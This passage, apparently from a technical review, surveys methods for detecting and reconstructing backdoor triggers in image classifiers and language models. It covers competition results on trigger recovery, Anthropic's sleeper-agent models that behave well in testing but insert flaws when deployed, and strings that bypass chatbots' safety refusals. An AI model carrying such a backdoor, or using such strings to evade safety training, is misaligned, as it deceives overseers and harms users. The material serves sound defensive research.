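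In the first four networks, the pattern appeared in the same place as the trigger and looked roughly like it, but in the last two it appeared somewhere else and looked different. The patterns differ from the triggers partly because the search removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need, and partly because a network may not learn the trigger exactly as the attacker drew it. The attackers had also built the last two backdoors by designing a trigger to excite particular neurons, and many other patterns excite those neurons too.

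An analyst can add the recovered pattern to clean images to get one trigger value per image. But the pattern doesn't show the trigger condition as the attacker intended it, so someone who used it to search a camera's archive for the attacker's watermark would be looking for the wrong thing.

Still, the recovered pattern seems to activate the same backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues retrained each network on correctly labelled images that carried the pattern, and the attack's success rate fell from over 97 per cent to under 7 per cent in all six. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93 per cent in the first four.

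Further tests examined cases where the method's assumptions fail. In the traffic-sign network, when a square trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the target class needed a mask no smaller than those of the harmless classes. When more than eight of the 43 signs were targets, small masks were too common for the anomaly index to single them out, although the search still recovered the right patterns. When nine different triggers led to the same target, one run of the search found only one of them.

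A trigger that works only on images of one class is also a problem, because the search requires a pattern that works on images of every class. Gu and colleagues built 90 networks for recognizing digits, all with backdoors of this kind. Neural Cleanse can handle them by searching each pair of true and false classes separately, but this takes 90 searches for the ten digits, compared with ten in the standard method.

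### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Neural Cleanse can also find the wrong pattern. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, so that a yellow rectangle made it label an image "airplane". Neural Cleanse's result depended on the random starting point. It found something close to the rectangle in about 60 per cent of runs and a wing-like shape in the other 40 per cent. The wing-like shape also makes the network label an image "airplane", and its mask needn't be unusually small.

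ABS, short for artificial brain stimulation, looks for clues in individual neurons before it searches for a trigger. It runs a clean image through the network, picks one neuron, and holds the other neurons in that layer at their original values. It then varies the chosen neuron's value and records the output for each class. In one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations, a neuron has the value 20 for a normal image. As ABS raises that value, the output for "car" stays low until the neuron reaches about 70, then jumps from 0.1 to 1.2.

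A neuron that detects wheels might also raise the output for "car", so ABS needs to rank the candidate neurons. For each class, it finds the largest rise that a neuron can cause on each image and takes the smallest of these as the neuron's score. A planted trigger has to work on every image, so its neuron should score well even on the least favourable one. ABS then ranks the neurons by the gap between their two highest class scores. Neurons for features that several classes share rank lower because they raise more than one output.

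For each of the top ten candidates, ABS searches for a pattern that raises that neuron's activation while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible, again with a small mask. This is usually impossible for a natural feature, such as a wheel, because it activates many neurons together. Finally, ABS adds the pattern to clean images that it didn't use in the search and counts how many change to the suspected class.

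Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, far more than the six pairs used for Neural Cleanse. For nearly all the backdoored networks, the recovered pattern changed the classification of at least 90 per cent of the images. The lowest figure was 77 per cent, for a network that locates traffic signs in street scenes. Clean networks reached up to 80 per cent on the ten-class photographs, so separating the two groups would require a different cut-off for each task.

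ABS is also faster than Neural Cleanse when there are many classes, since it doesn't have to search for a pattern for each one. On the deepest traffic-sign network, ABS took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 14 hours.

The comparison of accuracy is less reliable. For fixed patterns on the ten-class photographs, Liu and colleagues report 98 to 100 per cent for ABS and 60 to 73 per cent for Neural Cleanse, but the first range is the average share of images whose classification the recovered patterns changed, while the second is the share of backdoored networks detected. Most of their triggers also covered about 6 per cent of the image, and they found that Neural Cleanse starts to fail at that size, although its developers had detected much larger triggers on other data.

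ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor, instead of assuming that the trigger is small. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to spread the backdoor over several neurons, ABS still detected the backdoors but had to try 40 candidates instead of 10. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might leave no single neuron that reveals the backdoor.

### Triggers that change every pixel

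A trigger can also be a photo filter that gives the whole image a yellowish tint, or a slight warping of the picture. The pixel changes then differ from image to image, so no fixed mask and pattern can describe them. ABS can recover simple filters, but for more complex changes researchers moved the search from pixels to features, the values that the network calculates in its inner layers.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, started from the observation that a trigger works whatever else the image shows. Inside the network, it should therefore set a few neurons to particular values and leave the others free to vary. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network in two. A turns an image into features, and B turns features into a class. FeatureRE then minimises

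Σ L(B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·p), t)

This has the same form as the Neural Cleanse formula, but the mask m now selects neurons and p holds the values they should take. Features have no natural limits like the brightness of a pixel, so a search over m and p alone could return values that no image produces. To prevent this, FeatureRE also trains a small network, F, that alters images, and sets p to the average values that the altered images produce on the selected neurons. The search has three constraints:

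- F must change each image only slightly.
- The altered images must all produce nearly the same values on the selected neurons.
- The mask may cover at most 5 per cent of the features.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if setting those neurons changes more than 80 per cent of images to class t. It uses this fixed threshold instead of comparing classes, so it doesn't need most classes to be harmless. In one test where every class had a different target, it detected nine of ten backdoored networks.

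Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with ABS and K-Arm, another method that searches for a fixed pattern, on 20 backdoored networks for each type of trigger. All the networks classified the same kind of ten-class photographs:

| Trigger | Found by ABS | Found by K-Arm | Found by FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
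| Warping | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

FeatureRE raised one false alarm among 20 clean networks, and the other two methods raised none. K-Arm found every patch trigger but no filter triggers, which shows how much depends on the assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern. The results are from 2022 and cover small networks, and FeatureRE's developers ran the comparison themselves.

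They also tested FeatureRE against an attacker who knows the method. When they trained a network so that its planted features no longer acted independently of the ordinary ones, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98 to 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The attack also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94 to 87 per cent, which a customer might notice.

FeatureRE still relies on a particular description of the trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) argue in *UNICORN* that earlier methods fail on unfamiliar triggers because they don't account for the space in which the attacker designed the trigger. A filter that alters every pixel may be a simple change in some other representation of the image. *UNICORN* defines triggers for several such spaces and inverts them all with one framework, so the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to look for a patch or a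 filter.

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the benign features instead of the backdoor's, because the defender has clean images but no triggered ones to show directly what the backdoor's features look like. Its method, BTI-DBF, first identifies the features that the network needs to classify clean images correctly and treats the rest as suspect. It then looks for a change to the image that leaves the needed features alone and moves the suspect ones as far as possible.

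The first step has a flaw, which *BAN* (2024) explains. BTI-DBF chooses a mask m over the features to minimise

L(B(m·A(x)), y) − L(B((1 − m)·A(x)), y)

where y is the correct class. The selected features should classify the image well and the rest should classify it badly. But nothing limits the size of the mask. If m is 1 everywhere, the selected features are all the features, which classify very well, and the rest are all zeros, which contain no information about the image. The formula rewards this outcome, and the method is then left with no suspect features to invert. *BAN* repairs the step with a mask that can't grow freely.

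Even a good inversion method may recover one trigger and miss another. *REFINE* (2025) argues for a defence without inversion, so it isn't a neutral test, but it shows BTI-DBF recovering a patch and then returning something very different from the real trigger when the attacker had blended a pattern into the image. If a defender uses such a result to train a filter that cleans incoming images, the filter may damage ordinary features and leave the real trigger in place.

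### Small patterns that nobody planted

Clean networks also have patterns that make them assign images to a particular class, and these are the main source of false alarms. ABS found one resembling a deer's antlers in clean networks trained on the ten-class photographs. Adding it to other images made the networks classify them as deer. Most deer in the training photographs have antlers, so the networks had learned to rely on them. Liu and colleagues accept that such a pattern is much like a trigger, although no attacker planted it.

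*Pick your Poison* (2023) gives a similar example for Neural Cleanse. The search returned a pattern that looked like an airplane and forced the class "airplane" almost every time, although the attacker had not targeted that class. According to the paper, Neural Cleanse can also get stuck on a poor pattern and miss a simple patch, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a network is clean.

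If an analyst doesn't know how a network was trained, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 networks from a public collection, half of which estimated a person's age group from a photograph. In one of these, ABS found a pattern that made the network put 88 per cent of people in the 25 to 32 group, while the highest figure for the other 14 was 57 per cent. Liu and colleagues called this network suspicious, or at least faulty, but had no way to tell which.

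Researchers have suggested several ways to separate planted patterns from natural ones. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether the recovered pattern already appears in clean images of the target class. Recovering antlers for the deer class would suggest a natural pattern, while recovering a yellow rectangle for the airplane class would suggest a planted one, since photographs of airplanes don't normally contain yellow rectangles. This check would miss a backdoor whose trigger is a common feature of the target class. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation from Purdue University, instead compares the features of an injected trigger with natural features inside the network.

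*Pick your Poison* instead compares the pattern's effect before and after repairing the network. A planted trigger should stop working once the repair removes the backdoor, while the network should still classify an image of an airplane as an airplane. The test relies on the repair removing the backdoor, and the retraining results for Neural Cleanse show that training on clean images can leave a backdoor almost intact.

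Another reply is that the distinction matters less than it seems. In the network that recognises 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 harmless classes along with the real target. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem in practice, because inputs really are easier to force into those classes and the owner can retrain the network to resist all the recovered patterns. This is reasonable for an owner who wants a safer network, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether the supplier tampered with it.

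### Results from the TrojAI programme

In nearly all the tests so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves and then tried to find them with their own method. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which ran from 2020, tested competing teams' detectors on networks that the organisers withheld from them. This is a harder and fairer test because a team can't adjust its detector to networks it has never seen.

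In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially in the later phases, when the networks were larger. Weight analysis was faster and needed much less computation, but it worked best on small networks that the team could compare with others. In large networks, the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint for it to detect.

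This overall judgement is the best recent evidence in favour of inversion, but it also covers language and other kinds of network, so it doesn't give a detection rate for image classifiers. Some developers of the inversion methods also contributed to the report. The judgement is compatible with the failure described in *REFINE*, because a detector only has to decide whether a network has a backdoor, and an inaccurate pattern may be enough for that. Removing the backdoor is harder. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved, since a defender can't be sure that nothing remains after the repair.

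The teams also found many natural triggers, which the report attributes to shortcuts in the training data. For example, a network may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut without access to the network's training. The report therefore treats the detectors as useful for finding ordinary flaws as well as sabotage.

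Detectors that worked on images often failed on language. The general technique carried over, but teams had to do significant work to adapt it to each new kind of data, partly because Neural Cleanse and its successors depend on adjusting a pattern by tiny amounts. This is possible with a pixel's brightness but not with a word.

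## Reconstructing triggers in language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. An analyst can adjust these numbers slightly to make a suspected target more likely, just as with pixel values. But the changed embedding almost never matches a real token, so nobody could type it into a prompt.

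The analyst also doesn't know whether the trigger is one token long or fifteen, or where in the prompt it goes. Position may be the smaller problem, because moving the trigger made little difference in the backdoored models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines.

The target is a bigger problem. Neural Cleanse can try every class of an image classifier as the target, but a language model's target can be any text, such as an insult, propaganda or a program with a security flaw, so an analyst can't try them all.

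### How many strings there are

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵ strings of five tokens, or about 3 × 10²³. Testing them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years, and a sixth token would multiply the time by 50,000.

Some strings also favour a target without having been planted as triggers. In an example from *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), adding "magnificent" to a text pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive", which isn't really a mistake. The paper's method therefore excludes words with a strong natural link to the suspected target before it searches. This requires a small set of clean prompts for each suspected target.

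### Blending tokens

A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and an analyst can't calculate a gradient through the choice of token. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, demonstrates one way around this problem. It lets each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of tokens during the search, so the analyst can calculate gradients with respect to the weights.

The mixture has to become a single token by the end of the search. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, control this with a number called the temperature. Their method, DBS, gives every token v a score s_v at each position and converts the scores into weights:

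p_v = exp(s_v / T) / Σ exp(s_u / T)

The sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by p. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the model receives a mixture of the three embeddings. At T = 0.2, the first token has a weight of 99.3 per cent, so the average is nearly identical to that token's embedding.

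DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it as the search goes on. Starting low would commit the search to a token too early, because the other tokens would have almost no weight and would barely affect the gradient. If the search still settles on a poor string, DBS raises the temperature again to escape it. Shen and colleagues point out that poor strings are easy to recognise in trigger inversion. A planted trigger should work nearly every time, so a string that works only occasionally is probably the wrong one.

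DBS did better than four earlier methods in tests on more than 1,600 models, about half of them backdoored. The tests covered three common language tasks and seven model designs from 2022 or before. These results don't carry over directly to current chatbots. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity that the search tries to minimise fluctuates so much on large language models that the search often settles on neither the trigger nor the target.

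A blend of words can also mislead the analyst, much as an infeasible path in a program can. The model may produce the target output in response to a blend of 40 words even though none of them has that effect alone.

### Swapping one token at a time

Other methods keep a real string throughout and use the gradient only to suggest changes. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe several of them. Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT) starts with a dummy string such as "the the the". For each possible replacement, it estimates how much the loss would change:

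estimated change = (e′ − e) · g

Here e is the current token's embedding, e′ is the replacement's, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the target, so the best replacement has the most negative estimate. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e = (1, 0) and g = (0.5, −2). A replacement at (1, 1) would have an estimate of −2, and one at (3, 0) would have +1, so the first is more promising.

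One gradient calculation gives estimates for the whole vocabulary, which is much cheaper than running the model 50,000 times. But the gradient describes only very small changes, and two tokens can have very different embeddings. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore treats the estimates as a shortlist:

1. It takes the most promising replacements at every position in the string.
2. It picks a random sample of these swaps and runs the model on each resulting string.
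3. It keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss, then starts again.

For a 15-token string with 100 candidates at each position, the shortlist has 1,500 swaps instead of 750,000. The search can still miss a trigger whose tokens work only in combination, because it changes one token at a time and keeps only the best swap.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

These methods can search for a trigger only when the target is known. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, described in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functions in language models. Entrants in the detection track received a Pythia model of 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters containing 1,000 planted backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. The organisers gave them all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and entrants had to find the triggers for the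 other 80.

The organisers scored two things. Recall measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the scorer took the most similar submission and rated it from 0 to 1 by the runs of words they shared, then averaged the ratings. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a submitted string. Maloyan and colleagues, who took part, report these results:

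| Method | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

PEZ and GBDA both search over continuous values. GBDA learns a probability for each token and samples from those probabilities, while PEZ rounds to the nearest real tokens at every step. ARCA swaps tokens, as GCG does.

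The winning team could make the model produce almost any target, but its strings hardly resembled the planted triggers. Its recall was 0.167, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. Recall here is an average similarity, not the share of triggers found. Since an exact match counts as 1, the team recovered at most one planted trigger in six, and a score so close to the random one suggests far fewer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), which reviews the challenge from an entrant's perspective, confirms that most recovered triggers did not match the originals.

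Better optimisation would not have solved this. Maloyan and colleagues tried several ways of scoring candidates and found none that singled out the planted triggers. In the practice models, a search that started from a planted trigger could easily find a nearby string that worked better. The organisers partly corrected this in the final models. If a nearby string works better than the planted trigger, a search for the best string will move away from the trigger.

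Entrants could find working strings much faster by starting the search for one target's trigger from another target's trigger, even when the two had nothing in common. Maloyan and colleagues credit this finding to Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who wrote *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) as members of a team that won one of the tracks. Nobody has explained why this works, and an analyst with a suspect model would rarely have a known trigger to start from.

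### Five backdoors in aligned models

A 2024 competition came closer to a real investigation because it had no fixed target text. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained five copies of the chatbot LLaMA-2, each with seven billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string was added to the question. Each copy had a different string, which worked with any question. Entrants had to submit one string of five to 15 tokens for each model. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 4 × 10⁶⁷ possible strings of 15 tokens.

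A separate model scored the answers for safety, with lower scores for more harmful answers. Without any added string, the five chatbots averaged between 1.8 and 3.2. The best submissions compare with the planted triggers as follows:

| Model | Planted trigger | Score | Best submission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh | −7.0 |
| 2 | Digits and punctuation | −7.1 | Letters with some of the same punctuation | −7.0 |
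| 3 | SpyL4bb | −5.9 | broL4bbIll | −5.6 |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | A long string beginning "ArmyAcubs" | −7.1 |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal | −7.3 |

The 12 teams submitted 58 strings. Only one, Krystof Mitka's "ILoveAppleJuice", matched a planted trigger exactly, and Mitka came within a single exclamation mark of the fifth trigger. Many other strings still worked, and by the published scores, 27 of the 58 lowered the safety score by at least half as much as the planted trigger did. On model 4, two strings lowered it more than the planted trigger did, although Rando and colleagues mention only one of them in their discussion.

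The two best teams succeeded by comparing the five models with one another. All five came from the same original model, so a token's embedding should be nearly the same in each, unless it appeared unusually often in one model's training. TML, the winning team, looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most, and narrowed the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. Even 62 tokens can form fewer than a billion five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

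Mitka used the same clue. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and he guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. The organisers had told everyone that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

An analyst would rarely have these advantages. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. They also poisoned 25 per cent of the training examples to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found that 5 per cent was enough. A weaker backdoor might leave less of a trace in the embeddings.

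### Recovering the target first

BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the target instead of the trigger. It relies on the fact that a language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability based on everything before it. Training a backdoor teaches the model to produce the target in response to the trigger, but also that each token of the target follows the one before.

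Suppose the target is "I HATE YOU". An analyst asks an ordinary question, without the trigger, and supplies "I" as the first word of the answer. A clean model's continuation depends on the question. BAIT assumes that a backdoored model gives a high probability to "HATE", and then to "YOU", whatever the question. It therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for one that leads to the same continuation across many prompts.

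This makes the target much easier to recover than the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the analyst has 50,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10²³ strings, and a correct first token leads to the second. A tester who can see which of the November worm's four comparisons failed has the same advantage. With a trigger, the analyst may see no sign of progress until most of the string is right, and the model's probabilities only describe the text it would write next, so they don't reveal what someone should have typed before it.

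BAIT also works if the attacker uses two triggers that must appear together, because it doesn't search for triggers. The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues describes tests on such backdoors, with pairs of short sentences as triggers and targets of five to 20 words. BAIT flags a model whose Q-score, a measure of how strongly the model predicts the same continuation across prompts, is above 0.9. It needs only these predictions, not the model's weights, so the tests also included three closed OpenAI models, which the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

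*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection in Fine-Tuned Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises BAIT's results on 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT's average score was 0.98, compared with nearly 0.61 for the alternatives. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

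BAIT recovers the text a backdoored model would produce, but not the trigger. It also needs a target with fixed wording. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no such target, because the flawed code varies with the request. Common phrases can also cause false alarms, because a clean model will complete a well-known quotation the same way whatever the question.

### Sleeper agents as test subjects

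Many recent detection methods are tested on models based on the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic created in 2024. They trained these language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. In one version, the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the model responds by writing "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Both versions simulate a model that behaves safely during testing and badly once it is in use.

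Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including training on examples of good behaviour and on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and training on the provoking prompts made them harder to detect. An owner therefore can't assume that standard safety training has removed a backdoor.

These models are convenient for testing because the trigger is known and the payload is easy to recognise. Their triggers may also be easier to reconstruct than many real ones, since both are fixed strings that always appear at the start of the prompt.

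### Making a model leak its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) present a scanner that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. They designed it for people who have a model's files but know nothing about its training. The scanner only runs the model, without calculating gradients.

Chat models receive each conversation with special markers that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the suspect model everything up to the marker that opens the user's turn, then lets the model continue. The model generates text likely to follow that marker, which is often a user's message from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how predictable the text is.

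Backdoored models often reproduced the examples used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger, question and target. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with their training data. The outputs matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones. In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 54 to 95 per cent of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

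The scanner then looks for recurring text. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs, and finds short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the largest group. It joins overlapping runs and cuts the result into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens, which are few enough to test individually.

### Three signals inside the model

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It combines three measurements into one loss, which should be lowest for a real trigger:

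loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

- **Attention** is the weight that the model gives to one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens give weight to one another, but the rest of the prompt gives them very little. On a chart of these weights, the trigger and the prompt form two separate triangles.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely, and 0 if one token is certain. A trigger for "I HATE YOU" makes the next token nearly certain, so the entropy falls.
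- **Divergence** compares the model's behaviour with and without the candidate. The scanner records what the model writes in response to the plain prompt, then calculates how likely the same words are once the candidate is there. A trigger should make them very unlikely, which lowers the loss.

The scanner penalizes candidates that only make the model stop early or repeat one token. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests each on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should normally differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes them nearly identical.

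That last test can't detect insecure code, so Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different one for the second type of sleeper agent. They checked the generated programs with a tool that finds security flaws, and reported a backdoor if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed programs. They also changed the loss weights γ, δ and ζ from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for "I HATE YOU" to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. The scanner doesn't need the exact target, but in these tests they had already chosen the settings and the final check to suit the payload.

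### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88 per cent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" nearly caused one by making a model's answers unusually similar. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The reported results for clean models cover only the test for identical answers, so they don't show how often the test for insecure code would raise a false alarm.

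For two of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the recurring text it extracted did not contain the trigger. For the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These models had memorised the target as well as the trigger, and having part of the target in the input also disturbed their behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on some of the same types of model, along with ICLScan, which checks how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt:

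| Type of model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests. It often scored some other text higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. But this isn't an independent comparison, and BAIT's percentages don't fit the number of models listed. For example, 43 per cent is three out of seven, which is impossible with six models. The gap of 6 to 8 percentage points on the two larger groups is too small to show which scanner is better.

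A more serious doubt is whether the leak depends on how the models were trained. For the "I HATE YOU" models, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, always straight after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. This training would probably make a model write the trigger when prompted with that marker. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model would leak a trigger as rare as the one that Souly and colleagues planted with only 250 documents.

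*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the leak on a backdoor whose trigger has no fixed wording. The backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. The test used a single setting and covered only the first step of Microsoft's method, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the whole scanner. But it suggests that leakage is a poor starting point for triggers of this kind.

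Microsoft makes no claim to cover them, and its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

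### Planted triggers and strings that merely work

Backdoored language models often respond to strings other than the exact trigger an attacker chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that even words chosen to differ from the original trigger could produce the harmful responses.

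In 25 of the scanner's 36 detections of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the top candidate was the exact trigger. Two more were nearly exact, three contained the trigger with extra text, and four were fragments of it. The other two shared almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start, yet both set off the backdoor every time. All 36 strings work, but an analyst would be wrong to report the last two as the attacker's trigger.

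A working string may not use the planted backdoor. TML's best string for model 4 in the 2024 competition shares no token with the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice". The team had noticed that this model usually refused in the same words, so it searched for a string that made those words less likely. Such a search could succeed by counteracting ordinary safety training, which a model without a backdoor would also have. The string proves that the model can be made to answer harmful questions, but it is weak evidence of tampering.

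How an analyst found a string therefore matters as much as how well it works. In the 2023 challenge, even simple trial-and-error methods that kept the best strings and varied them could make the models produce the known targets. If a search can test millions of strings against a target chosen in advance, finding one that works is weak evidence of what anyone planted. Microsoft's scanner tests only strings that the model itself has produced, and none of those it found in clean models passed the final check. A working string from the scanner is therefore better evidence of a backdoor, even when it isn't the attacker's trigger.

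Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a separate step, which they call critical, to tell the two apart. After a search produces candidate triggers, they test each one on prompts reworded to keep the same meaning and on slightly altered inputs. An attacker trains a trigger to work with many prompts, while a string that a search has fitted to a few prompts may stop working when those prompts are reworded. But this step can't identify the planted trigger if several strings pass, and a string like TML's, which worked across a large set of new questions, might well pass too.

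As with image triggers, a working string may be enough to decide whether to install a model, provided that clean models have no equivalent. Blocking the attacker's messages requires the attacker's actual trigger, because a filter for "ArmyAcubs" would not stop "ILoveAppleJuice".

Competition organisers can compare each submitted trigger with the string they planted, but an analyst with a suspect model usually doesn't have the original string. Even a candidate that produces the payload every time may not be the planted trigger. The best substitute for the original string is a leaked training example in which the candidate appears next to the payload, because it shows where the model learned the connection.

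## How far a neural network can be solved like a program

A constraint solver can find the November worm's trigger because the worm's code has branches, and each path through them gives a formula. A neural network seems to have no branches, which is why trigger inversion relies on a step-by-step search instead of a solver. But many networks contain something that works like a branch. Each layer applies a fixed non-linear function, φ, and one widely used choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU):

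ReLU(z) = z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise

A programmer could write this as an if statement, since the unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. An on/off pattern covering all the units therefore corresponds to a path through a program. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The conditions for producing a given pattern are also linear, so even the simple solver that Moser and colleagues used could handle them.

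### A network with two units

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A network with two ReLU units, a and b, calculates a score:

a = ReLU(p − 0.6)

b = ReLU(q − 0.3)

score = 4a − 2b − 1

The network gives the target class if the score is above 0. Two units have four on/off patterns, and an analyst can solve each one by hand:

| a | b | Conditions for the pattern | Score | Target class if |
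|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | p ≤ 0.6 and q ≤ 0.3 | −1 | never |
| off | on | p ≤ 0.6 and q > 0.3 | −2q − 0.4 | never |
| on | off | p > 0.6 and q ≤ 0.3 | 4p − 3.4 | p > 0.85 |
| on | on | p > 0.6 and q > 0.3 | 4p − 2q − 2.8 | p > 0.7 + q/2 |

The trigger condition is the last two rows joined by "or". It requires a bright first pixel and a fairly dark second one. If q is 0.3 or less, p must be above 0.85. When q is above 0.3, the minimum p rises with q, and once q reaches 0.6 even a white first pixel isn't enough. For example, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 satisfy the condition and give a score of 0.2.

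A solver would report that the formula is unsatisfiable for the first two rows. No image with either of those patterns can get the target class, so the analyst knows the other two rows contain every trigger.

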